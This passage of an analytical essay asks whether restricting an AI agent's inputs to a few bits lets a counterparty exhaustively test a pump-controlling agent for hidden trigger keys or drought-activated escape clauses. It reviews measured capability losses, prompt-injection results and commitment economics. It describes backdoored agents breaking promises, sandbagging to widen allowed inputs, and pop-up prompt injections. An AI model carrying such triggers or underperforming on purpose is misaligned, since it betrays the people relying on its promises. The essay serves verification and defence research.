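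If the agent has to read full reports to learn those details, she can only test a sample of possible reports. A thousand clean simulations would then give her some evidence about how the agent behaves in droughts like the ones she simulated, but much less about how it will behave in next summer's, especially if the owner has trained it to recognise genuine later news.

The owner and his neighbour can also reduce his reason to cheat by agreeing on a separate quota for each drought level. The neighbour then knows how much water she might lose in a dry year, and she can check the agent against the limit for each level. Someone other than the owner has to set the drought index, because he could otherwise raise his quota by reporting a drought.

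## Measuring the loss on a working agent

The owner will want to know how much capability the agent loses under a restriction before he accepts it. Losses measured on other agents are only a rough guide, because they depend on the model, the task and the quality of the interface. He and the neighbour can measure the loss directly by running the same agent on the same tasks at several bit caps.

### Drawing the curve

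They first need a set of realistic tasks, such as simulated weeks at the reservoir, and a score for each. They then build interfaces capped at, say, 0, 7, 14, 20, 30, 40 and 128 bits, and run the agent with each one and with no cap. The model, its instructions, its tools and the number of steps it may take stay the same.

The graph plots the task success rate against the cap, which is the total number of bits allowed between complete resets, not the bits per step. A vertical line at 30 bits (40 for a fast controller) marks the most the neighbour can test, and another at 128 bits marks the length of a safe trigger key. If the curve is flat by 30 bits, the owner loses almost nothing by setting the cap low enough for the neighbour to test everything. If it keeps rising until 500 bits, any cap low enough to keep out a key will make the agent noticeably worse.

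Many interfaces have the same cap, and some are much better than others. The designer should try several at each cap on practice tasks and then score the best one on new tasks, since its practice score may just have been luck. The curve still shows only what the best interface found so far can do.

Watering and negotiating need separate curves, because an average could hide a large loss in one of them. Each curve should come with the money spent per task, the delay per decision and the hours it took to build the interface. It should also come with the number of broken quotas, since an agent that sees less may break its promise by accident.

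A restriction can also change the agent's behaviour for reasons other than missing information. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) separates two such effects in coding agents with a token limit by keeping the limit fixed and varying only whether the agent knows about it. The same comparison would work for a bit cap. An agent that knows it is reading a summary might act more cautiously than one that takes the summary for the whole letter.

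### How many tasks are enough

If an agent succeeds on a share *p* of *n* tasks, the 95% uncertainty is roughly

± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n).

At a success rate of 60%, this gives:

| Tasks | Uncertainty either way |
|---|---|
| 20 | 21 points |
| 100 | 10 points |
| 500 | 4 points |
| 1,000 | 3 points |

If each cap is tested on different tasks, the difference between two caps' results is more uncertain than either result. Measuring that difference to within 3 percentage points would take about 2,050 tasks per cap. Testing both caps on the same tasks requires far fewer, because only tasks whose outcome changes between caps add to the uncertainty. If the outcome changes on one task in ten, about 430 tasks are enough.

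The same agent can also pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 bugs. Depending on the agent, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. With typical variation, detecting a 2-point difference takes about 9 runs of each version, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. Repeating runs doesn't make up for a small or unusual set of tasks, though.

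The variation persisted when the agents always chose the most likely word, partly because of rounding differences in the software that runs the models. The neighbour therefore needs software that gives exactly the same answer at the pump as on her machine, or the agent may do something at the pump that she never saw in her tests.

A small measured loss doesn't prove that the real loss is small. *BudgetBench* (2026), a protocol for testing agents' memory at several budgets, warns that an uncertainty range containing zero doesn't show that two versions are equal. If the measured loss is 1 point, give or take 7, the real loss could be 8 points.

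In *The Complexity Trap*, Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) put the cost of one coding task with their strongest model at $0.61 to $1.29. At that rate, running eight versions three times each on 1,000 tasks would cost about $15,000 to $31,000. Running 100 tasks at every cap, and the full 1,000 only at the caps closest to the lines, would cost less.

### Three published curves

Hu and colleagues compared different hint lengths on only 20 bugs, so a rise from 12 bugs fixed to 15 could easily be due to chance. Even their shortest hints were longer than 128 bits, which is enough to hold a key.

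Rinberg and colleagues tested a much narrower channel. Claude Haiku, a small model, tried a problem, asked a stronger model, Claude Opus, ten yes/no questions about its own solution, and then revised it using the answers. Opus therefore passed on exactly 10 bits. Of the problems that Haiku had failed and Opus had solved, Haiku now got between 7% and 72% right, depending on the benchmark.

The 72% comes from 12 problems, so it is uncertain by about 25 points. The 10 bits also contributed little to it, since Haiku still solved 67% of those problems when it answered its own questions. Across the eight benchmarks, having Opus answer instead changed the result by between −4 and +9 points, so most of the improvement came from the extra thinking. Any test of a bit cap that uses a second model needs a control in which the first model answers its own questions.

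Asking 100 questions instead of 10 brought only small and inconsistent gains, which suggests the curve is nearly flat across the range that interests the neighbour. But the cap applied only to the help, while Haiku read every problem in full, and a problem can easily contain a key.

In *Priced Guidance*, Wen, Ma and Liang (2026) measured how many bits a model needs to reach the main idea of a research paper without seeing it. The model asks multiple-choice questions and gives each possible answer a probability. A guide who knows the paper picks the answer, and an answer with probability *p* counts as −log₂ p bits. If the model makes no random choices, the probabilities of all possible exchanges add up to 1, so at most 2⁴⁰ complete exchanges can total 40 bits or less. A limit on the total can therefore work as a bit cap.

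For half of 87 recent papers, Claude Fable 5.1 needed no more than 69.9 bits. A combination of three models needed 55.8, and the open-weight model GLM 5.3 needed 102.4. This curve is therefore still rising between the 40-bit and 128-bit lines. With 87 papers, a success rate of 50% is uncertain by about 10 percentage points. The test is also strict because it requires the model to reach one particular idea, and a model may have other good ideas without guidance.

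### Coding agents that forget old outputs

Most experiments that reduce what agents see aim to save money rather than to block hidden triggers. Coding agents read long files and test results, which the model has to process again at every step. In Lindenbauer and colleagues' early tests, such outputs made up about 84% of the text in an average turn.

They replaced every output more than ten turns old with a short placeholder, but kept the agent's reasoning and commands. The table gives the results on the 500 bugs of SWE-bench Verified. Each success rate is uncertain by 3 to 4 points.

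| Model | Success, full → reduced | Cost per bug, full → reduced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0% → 15.0% | $1.12 → $0.55 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0% → 24.6% | $0.51 → $0.46 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4% → 54.8% | $1.29 → $0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8% → 35.6% | $0.41 → $0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4% → 36.4% | $0.56 → $0.24 |

Only the 4-point loss in the last row was statistically clear. That agent did worse when a model summarised the old turns instead, fixing only 31.4%.

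The ten-turn window suited the agent program SWE-agent, but in a smaller test it made another program, OpenHands, perform much worse. The researchers had to extend the window to 58 turns to recover the loss. OpenHands keeps failed attempts in its history, so ten turns contain less useful material. A designer who copied the ten-turn setting without testing it would therefore overestimate how much performance the restriction has to sacrifice.

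### Browsing agents that see part of the page

Web pages are even longer. *FocusAgent* (Kerboua, Omidi Shayegan and colleagues, 2025) used a small model to read each page and choose which lines the acting model would see, which removed between 50% and 63% of the text. The figures below are for 330 office tasks (WorkArena) and 381 tasks on copies of ordinary websites (WebArena), with an uncertainty of 4 to 5 points.

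| Acting model | WorkArena, full → trimmed | WebArena, full → trimmed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 53.6% → 53.2% | 36.5% → 39.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56.7% → 52.7% | 44.6% → 39.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 27.0% → 38.2% | 22.0% → 21.8% |

The agent's success rate depended heavily on the reading model's instructions. On 114 forum tasks, GPT-4.1 succeeded 52.6% of the time when the reading model was told to keep lines it was unsure about, but 39.5% when the reading model's instructions didn't mention doubtful cases.

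Trimming also blocked most prompt injections. When attackers put instructions in a pop-up, GPT-4.1 followed them 90.4% of the time with full pages and 1.0% with trimmed pages and a warning. But it completed only 2.0% of its tasks under attack, compared with 51.8% when there was no attack. The reader had removed the pop-up from the text, including the button to close it, but the pop-up still covered the page. An attacker who can't steer a restricted agent can still stop it from working, so the owner should also measure task success under attack.

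Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Observation Reduction for Web Agents*, needed 232 hours of computing to compare 11 trimming methods in 32 configurations on 33 tasks. To develop a faster test, they started from successful runs and removed parts of a page until the agent failed, then narrowed these down to the smallest set whose removal still caused failure. This set contained fewer than two elements on average. A trimming method that keeps these elements is likely to do well, and checking whether they are kept takes less than an hour for all the configurations.

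They used this to tune a simple program that kept about a fifth of each page. On WorkArena, it cut the time per step from 65.7 to 30.2 seconds and kept 84% of the original successes. On WebLinx, a collection of single browsing steps, the agent ran 3.1 times as fast and kept 89% of the original successes. Using a large model to choose the elements could take over 100 seconds per page, longer than the agent would have needed to read the whole page.

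Tasks in the two benchmarks also depended on different parts of the page. Removing all visible text lost essential elements in 59.5% of cases on WebLinx and 30.5% on WorkArena, where hidden labels in the page's code mattered more. A trimming rule that works on one site may fail on another. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) applied one set of trimming rules to three kinds of shopping agent, each with two models. The rules saved tokens in all six cases, but success rose in three and fell slightly in the other three.

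### Shorter text can still hold a key

The agents still see far too much, although these results seem encouraging for the neighbour. A token can hold up to about 17 bits, so a 128-bit key fits in eight tokens. WorkArena pages have 40,000 tokens or more. Keeping a fifth of the shortest page leaves about 8,000 tokens, enough to hold 133,000 bits, or more than 1,000 such keys. The coding agents still read each new output in full and keep it in context for ten turns.

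The losses are small because most of what these methods remove is useless or easy to recover. A coding agent that has forgotten a file can open it again. A browsing agent rarely needs the menus and advertisements around the button it has to press. Under a bit cap, reopening the file would use more of the allowance, and the cap would also have to remove text the agent needs.

Enomoto and colleagues' tiny sets of essential elements don't show that an agent could work from two elements alone. An agent that fails without a button may also need the rest of the page to understand what the button does.

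### Summaries of a long task

When an agent's history no longer fits in its memory, many systems replace it with a summary, a step called compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) compared five compaction methods with three leading models on three benchmarks of long tasks. Methods that discarded more lowered some models' scores by up to 20 points and did not lower others. The paper attributes this to the tasks' goals never changing and the agent's work staying on disk, where the agent can look up most of what the summary left out.

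Rules that appear only in the conversation are harder to recover. On a programming benchmark, the first summary dropped an average of about a third of the rules against cheating, and later summaries dropped more. A pump agent could lose its quota the same way, so the quota should be in the fixed instructions or, better, in a program that can switch off the pump.

Performance drops more on other tasks. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) took successful agent runs, compacted the agents' history partway through and let them continue. Compacting later in the run led to worse results on search tasks but better results on coding tasks. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) used AppWorld, a set of simulated phone apps in which agents can look everything up again. Agents still succeeded less often as the space for history shrank, and the drop was much sharper on longer tasks.

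An average can also hide a loss of reliability. *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) gave an agent three attempts at each task. As the space for context shrank, the share of tasks the agent passed every time fell faster than the share it passed at least once, and the agent took more steps. The owner can't run the same dry week three times and keep the best result, so he should look at the share of tasks the agent passes every time.

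### Hiding inputs or retraining the agent

The quickest test is to hide information from an agent trained on full inputs, but this may exaggerate the loss. An agent used to reading letters might handle a form badly at first, much as the chat models described earlier did badly on general-knowledge questions in an unfamiliar format. The owner can retrain the agent on the restricted inputs and measure again. The difference between the two results shows how much of the loss came from unfamiliarity.

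Retraining is harder when the agent writes its own summaries. *RECAP* (2026) points out that the usual reward, success or failure at the end of a long task, gives little information about which summary caused a failure.

Researchers have also trained agents from the start to use few bits. In *Robust Predictable Control*, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) penalized a simulated robot for each bit it took from its observations, except for what it could have predicted. The robot therefore learned to predict what would happen next and to avoid situations it would have to watch closely. On a walking task at 0.3 bits per observation, it scored 3,562. An earlier method that also used memory scored 1,978, and simpler ones scored about 530.

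Saving bits also changed how the agents behaved. In a driving simulation, agents with fewer bits overtook less often and stayed further behind the car in front. A pump agent might similarly keep more water in reserve so that it doesn't need precise readings. It could then meet the quota in every test and still leave the crops drier, so the score has to include the harvest.

Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that agents limited to few bits will often get less reward on the task they trained for. Their method also limits only the average number of bits per observation, so it doesn't give the neighbour a bit cap. At 0.3 bits per observation, 1,000 observations still add up to 300 bits. The compressor is also part of the agent and receives the full observations, so an owner could train it to let a key through.

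The owner can also distort the measurement by training the agent to do badly on narrow inputs, so that the neighbour allows wider ones. She can check by running the same test with a public model. If that model does well on 20 bits and his doesn't, he needs to explain the difference.

### Strong models, familiar tasks and rare weeks

The same restriction can help one model and hurt another. Trimming pages raised Qwen3-235B's success on office tasks by 11 points but lowered Claude's by 4. By Blackwell's theorem, an ideal decision-maker working alone never does better with less information, so Qwen must have been using the full pages poorly. But when agents had to plan before seeing any data, as in CaMeL, the strongest models lost the least. The owner should therefore repeat the measurement whenever the model changes.

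Agents may also remember the answers to public benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 bugs, so an agent that had memorised every fix would need only 9 bits to pick the right one. It would appear able to repair software through a channel narrow enough for the neighbour to test in ten minutes. A run with no input wouldn't expose this, because the agent wouldn't know which bug it was facing, so the tasks have to be newer than the model. Wen and colleagues used papers from May to September 2026 and first screened them by title for signs that the models knew them.

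Rare tasks need a separate test. If the dam cracks in one week out of 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 weeks has a 37% chance of containing no cracks. The designer should simulate perhaps a hundred cracks, measure the average loss in those weeks, and multiply it by the frequency of cracks. Suppose the restriction costs the owner $5 in an ordinary week and $20,000 in a week with a crack. The average loss is then $25 a week, and four fifths of it comes from weeks that a random sample might miss.

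## Weighing the loss against the value of being believed

Whether the owner should accept a restriction depends on both the measured loss and what he gains if the neighbour believes his promise. By Blackwell's theorem, less information can never help someone who decides alone, but it may help the owner because the neighbour decides when to pump partly by what she thinks his agent will do.

### When knowing less pays

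*Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2021) describes a game in which information hurts both players. Someone draws a card that is equally likely to be red or black. One player guesses the colour aloud, then the other guesses. If they name the same colour, each gets $2. Otherwise, whoever is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing. When neither has seen the card, the second player names the opposite colour and each wins $3 on average. When both have seen it, they both name the true colour and get $2 each.

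In some cases, information hurts only the player who receives it. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of two firms that make the same product. Suppose the product costs nothing to make, and its price is $120 minus the number of units on sale. If the firms choose their output at the same time, each makes 40 units and earns $1,600. If the second firm sees the first one's output before choosing, the first makes 60. The second can then do no better than make 30, which earns it $900. The second firm would be better off if the first believed it would make 40 regardless of what it saw, but the first knows that it won't.

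Bertschinger and colleagues prove that in almost any game, some small change leaves a player with less information but better off, provided there are no limits on how the information may change. Rounding the water level may not be such a change. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, more information can't hurt a player. *Positive value of information in games* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 2003) identifies another class of games, in which everyone gains from more information.

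Ignorance helps only if the other side knows about it. Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, argues that the usual examples of harmful information compare two different games, and that if both situations are treated as parts of one larger game, a player can't end up worse off when only that player's information improves. The second firm is hurt because the first knows it is watching. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining* (later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, 1960), argues that giving up flexibility is wasted unless the other side can see and understand it. He also notes that a bargainer known to be unreachable has an advantage because nobody can talk him out of his position. An owner who narrows his agent's inputs without letting the neighbour check gives up capability and gets nothing in return.

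A restriction may even improve the owner's bargaining position. *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (Wittbrodt, 2025) studies a bargainer who can't tell how close the deadline is and can therefore credibly refuse a last-minute ultimatum. The other side may make concessions to avoid losing the deal. Suppose the neighbour would earn $5,000 from her preferred deal and $3,000 from the owner's. In one equilibrium, the owner's agent accepts her preferred deal immediately only 60% of the time, and sometimes they reach no deal. So hiding the date to block a trigger could win the owner better terms, at the risk of losing some deals.

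### Payoffs for the two farms

At the reservoir, the main benefit of narrow inputs is that the neighbour can test the agent. Suppose the two farms earn the following amounts in a season.

| Situation | Owner | Neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement, both pump early | $40,000 | $30,000 |
| She trusts him, full inputs, he keeps the promise | $50,000 | $40,000 |
| She trusts him, narrow inputs, he keeps the promise | $48,500 | $40,000 |
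| She trusts him, full inputs, he breaks the promise | $50,100, or $55,000 in a drought | $10,000 |

If *c* is her confidence that he will keep the promise, trusting him earns her 40,000c + 10,000(1 − c) dollars on average. This is more than $30,000 if *c* is above two thirds.

If the restriction raises her confidence from below two thirds to above it, the owner gains the agreement and should accept any loss up to $10,000, or 20% of his harvest. If her confidence stays below two thirds, the restriction gains him nothing. If she already trusts him enough to agree, he should accept no loss. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (2026) finds the same cut-off in a model where one side proposes policies and the other approves them. In that model, the proposer no longer values commitment once the responder is sure to accept anyway.

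### The largest loss worth accepting

Usually he won't know exactly how much she stands to lose, so he can't tell how much confidence she needs. Suppose that, as far as he knows, her threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The chance that she trusts him is then equal to her confidence. Let c₀ be her confidence with full inputs, c₁ her confidence with narrow ones, G the $10,000 he gains from a trusted agreement, and L his loss from the restriction. If she refuses, he gives the agent its full inputs back. On average he earns

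40,000 + c₀G without the restriction, and

40,000 + c₁(G − L) with it.

The two are equal when

L = G(1 − c₀/c₁),

and this is the largest loss he should accept.

| Her confidence, before → after | Largest loss worth accepting | Share of his harvest |
|---|---|---|
| 10% → 90% | $8,889 | 17.8% |
| 50% → 90% | $4,444 | 8.9% |
| 50% → 60% | $1,667 | 3.3% |
| 80% → 90% | $1,111 | 2.2% |

A loss of $1,500 is worth accepting in the first three rows but not the last. With a rise from 50% to 90%, he comes out $2,650 ahead per season, before the cost of building the interface and testing the agent. That adds up to $13,250 over five seasons, but one season's gain might not cover the work. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (2026) predicts for similar reasons that markets run by AI agents will adopt verification first where the same parties trade often and for large sums.

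If he loses more than he gains, the neighbour could pay part of the loss. At 90% confidence, she expects to earn $7,000 more by trusting him than by pumping early.

All this assumes the owner means to keep his word. A dishonest owner has more reason to refuse the restriction, because he would also lose the chance to cheat, which is worth up to $5,000 in a drought. If an owner refuses a restriction that would cost an honest owner little, she should probably trust him less.

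Her confidence can't reach 100% either, however well she tests. He could still walk down to the reservoir and run the pump by hand.

### If a drought can still set off the escape clause

Suppose her 50% doubt consists of a 10% chance that he pumps by hand or swaps the agent, and a 40% chance that he has built in an escape clause and will use it this season. A restriction that lets her test every input removes the 40% and raises her confidence to 90%.

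Now suppose the agent still reads full drought reports, which she can't test exhaustively. An owner who would have planted a key can plant a drought trigger instead. The 40% risk doesn't disappear, but it now matters only if a drought comes. If the chance of a drought is *d*, her confidence is 0.9 − 0.4d, and the largest loss worth accepting becomes

L = G(1 − 0.5/(0.9 − 0.4d)).

If the chance of drought is 10%, this is $4,186, only slightly less than before. It falls to $1,667 at 75% and to zero if drought is certain. With the payoffs in the table, she stops trusting him once the chance of drought passes 58%. If a breach would leave her with nothing instead of $10,000, she stops at 38%.

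So a restriction with this gap supports the agreement in ordinary years but fails when a drought is coming, which is when she most needs to rely on it. Replacing the reports with the five-level index would close the gap.

### What reservoirs lose with narrow inputs

The $1,500 loss is invented, but research on real reservoirs gives some idea of whether it is plausible. Most water systems already run on very little information. Their operating rules typically use only the amount in storage and the season, and more rarely a forecast of the inflow (Zaniolo, Giuliani and Herman, 2026, *Toward Joint Information Selection and Policy Learning in Water Resources Management*).

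*Exact value functions and sensitivities for energy storage by fast Legendre transforms* (2026) uses real data to simulate a Norwegian reservoir in a dry year. The operating policy had information only up to the end of the current week and used an estimate of what the remaining water would be worth afterwards. When the estimate came from an average over 11 years of weather, costs were 0.25% higher than with perfect foresight. They were 3.07% higher when the average left out the dry year, and 57.7% higher with no estimate at all. This is encouraging because the owner can put such an estimate into the published weights before the neighbour's test, so it takes up no input bits. But the simulation covered a single reservoir with nobody else pumping from it.

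*Approximate dynamic programming for profit estimation of connected hydro reservoirs* (2022) puts the value of perfect information at less than 10% in two case studies. No forecast can be worth more than perfect information, so an agent that sees no forecasts would lose less than 10% if it planned as well as the paper's method.

Giuliani and Castelletti (2015), in *Making the most of data*, found the opposite at the Hoa Binh reservoir in Vietnam. They report that choosing the most useful extra information for its operators improved results by 40% near the desired balance between hydropower and flood control. A loss that large would far exceed any figure in the break-even table. Turner, Bennett and colleagues (2017), in *Complex relationship between seasonal streamflow forecast skill and value in reservoir operations*, found that in reservoirs that supply water, the stored water makes forecasts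 unnecessary for long periods, and accuracy matters mainly during severe drought. This may explain part of the difference, since Hoa Binh also has to prevent floods, and a few days' warning of a flood is presumably very valuable.

### Narrowing only the promised act

The owner's promise covers only pumping, so he can split his system in two. An adviser reads everything, negotiates over water and decides what to plant. A separate controller runs the pump and sees only a few bits of information.

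Schelling describes a similar restriction in tariff talks. If negotiators may discuss only cheese and cars, and aren't authorized even to take notice of other goods, the other side can't extract concessions by making a threat about a third tariff. The rest of the government can still know about the threat.

Suppose the controller gets the 7 bits for level and forecast, the 11-bit record of quota, day and last answer, and 4 bits of advice that choose one of 16 pumping plans. These 22 bits allow about 4.2 million combinations, which a thousand machines could test in 70 minutes at one second per combination. The owner keeps his adviser's full ability for everything except pumping, where he loses only what 16 plans can't express.

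The advice has to count as an input because the adviser sees everything the controller doesn't and could pass on a trigger in shortened form, as a dishonest reader could in the hint-passing designs. But once the neighbour has tested all 16 plans in every state, she doesn't need to inspect the adviser.

This works only if the adviser has no other way to do what the owner promised not to do, such as replacing the controller, switching on a second pump or sending a tanker to the reservoir. The design works well for a promise to take no more than a quota, but not for a promise not to harm the neighbour's crop, which the adviser could break by buying up the water upstream.

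### Other ways to be believed

Narrow inputs have to compete with other assurances, some of which are cheaper.

| Assurance | Main cost to the owner | What the neighbour has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow inputs | Lost performance, $1,500 a season in the example, plus building and testing | The program that narrows the inputs, and that the tested agent runs the pump |
| Training witnessed by both sides | Revealing his data and methods | The random numbers, the data, and that honest training produces an agent that keeps promises |
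| A policy simple enough to read | Whatever a simple policy does worse | Her own reading, and that this policy runs the pump |
| A deposit forfeited on breach | Interest on the money | The meter and whoever holds the deposit |

Witnessed training doesn't restrict the agent's inputs, but the witnesses also have to check the random numbers, and they would miss an agent that had learned by itself to break quotas in a drought. A readable policy avoids both problems. This approach overlaps with limiting observation, because a controller that has no memory and observes 18 bits is equivalent to a table of 262,144 rows, and a program can check every row.

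A deposit can be cheap. If cheating in a drought is worth $5,000 and the meter catches 80% of breaches, any deposit above $6,250 makes cheating unprofitable. A $30,000 deposit, paid to the neighbour after a proven breach, would cover her whole loss. At 5% interest, tying up $6,250 for half a year costs about $156, and tying up $30,000 costs $750.

But a deposit works only if the neighbour can collect it. Schelling warns that when someone backs a commitment by betting with a third party, the other side can pay that party to cancel the bet. The owner might try the same with whoever holds his deposit. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests smart contracts, programs that carry out an agreement automatically, but they would still need a trustworthy meter. The neighbour might also decide not to collect. Crémer's *Arm's Length Relationships* (1995) shows that making it easier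 to learn about someone's performance can make it harder to commit to threats against them. If she can easily find out that a breach was an accident, the owner may expect her to forgive it.

Secure hardware is best used alongside these methods. It can prove to an outsider which program is running, which would help her confirm that the agent at the pump is the one she tested. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, cite a slowdown of at most 7% on recent NVIDIA chips. They also describe how such hardware can enforce a promise to forget, which would make memory resets easier to verify. However, researchers have broken some of the hardware's protections by measuring signals such as timing, and the hardware can't show what the program will do when a trigger arrives.

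### Is it worth narrowing inputs at all?

One can argue that limiting what the agent observes is almost never worth the loss. For a promise as simple as a quota, the farms could fit a valve that closes when the meter reaches the limit, and let the agent read whatever it likes. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) offers some support for this. It studies people who expect to learn something useful later but also expect to be tempted to overspend, and finds that the best plan always includes a minimum level of savings. That minimum rules out certain choices without hiding any information.

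Limiting an agent's inputs often fails for promises that a valve can't enforce, such as a promise to negotiate in good faith. For many promises that fall between these and the ones a valve can enforce, a deposit costs a few hundred dollars.

For the pump's quota this argument seems right, and the owner should fit the valve. The argument is weaker when the promise is to ignore something. Suppose the owner also sells water and promises that his price won't depend on who is buying. A valve can't enforce that. A deposit doesn't help much, because prices change with the water level and the forecast, and the neighbour could rarely prove that she paid more because of her name. If the agent never learns the buyer's name, or anything that reveals it, it can't favour anyone. Similarly, an agent's promise not to give in to threats is most convincing if threats never reach it.
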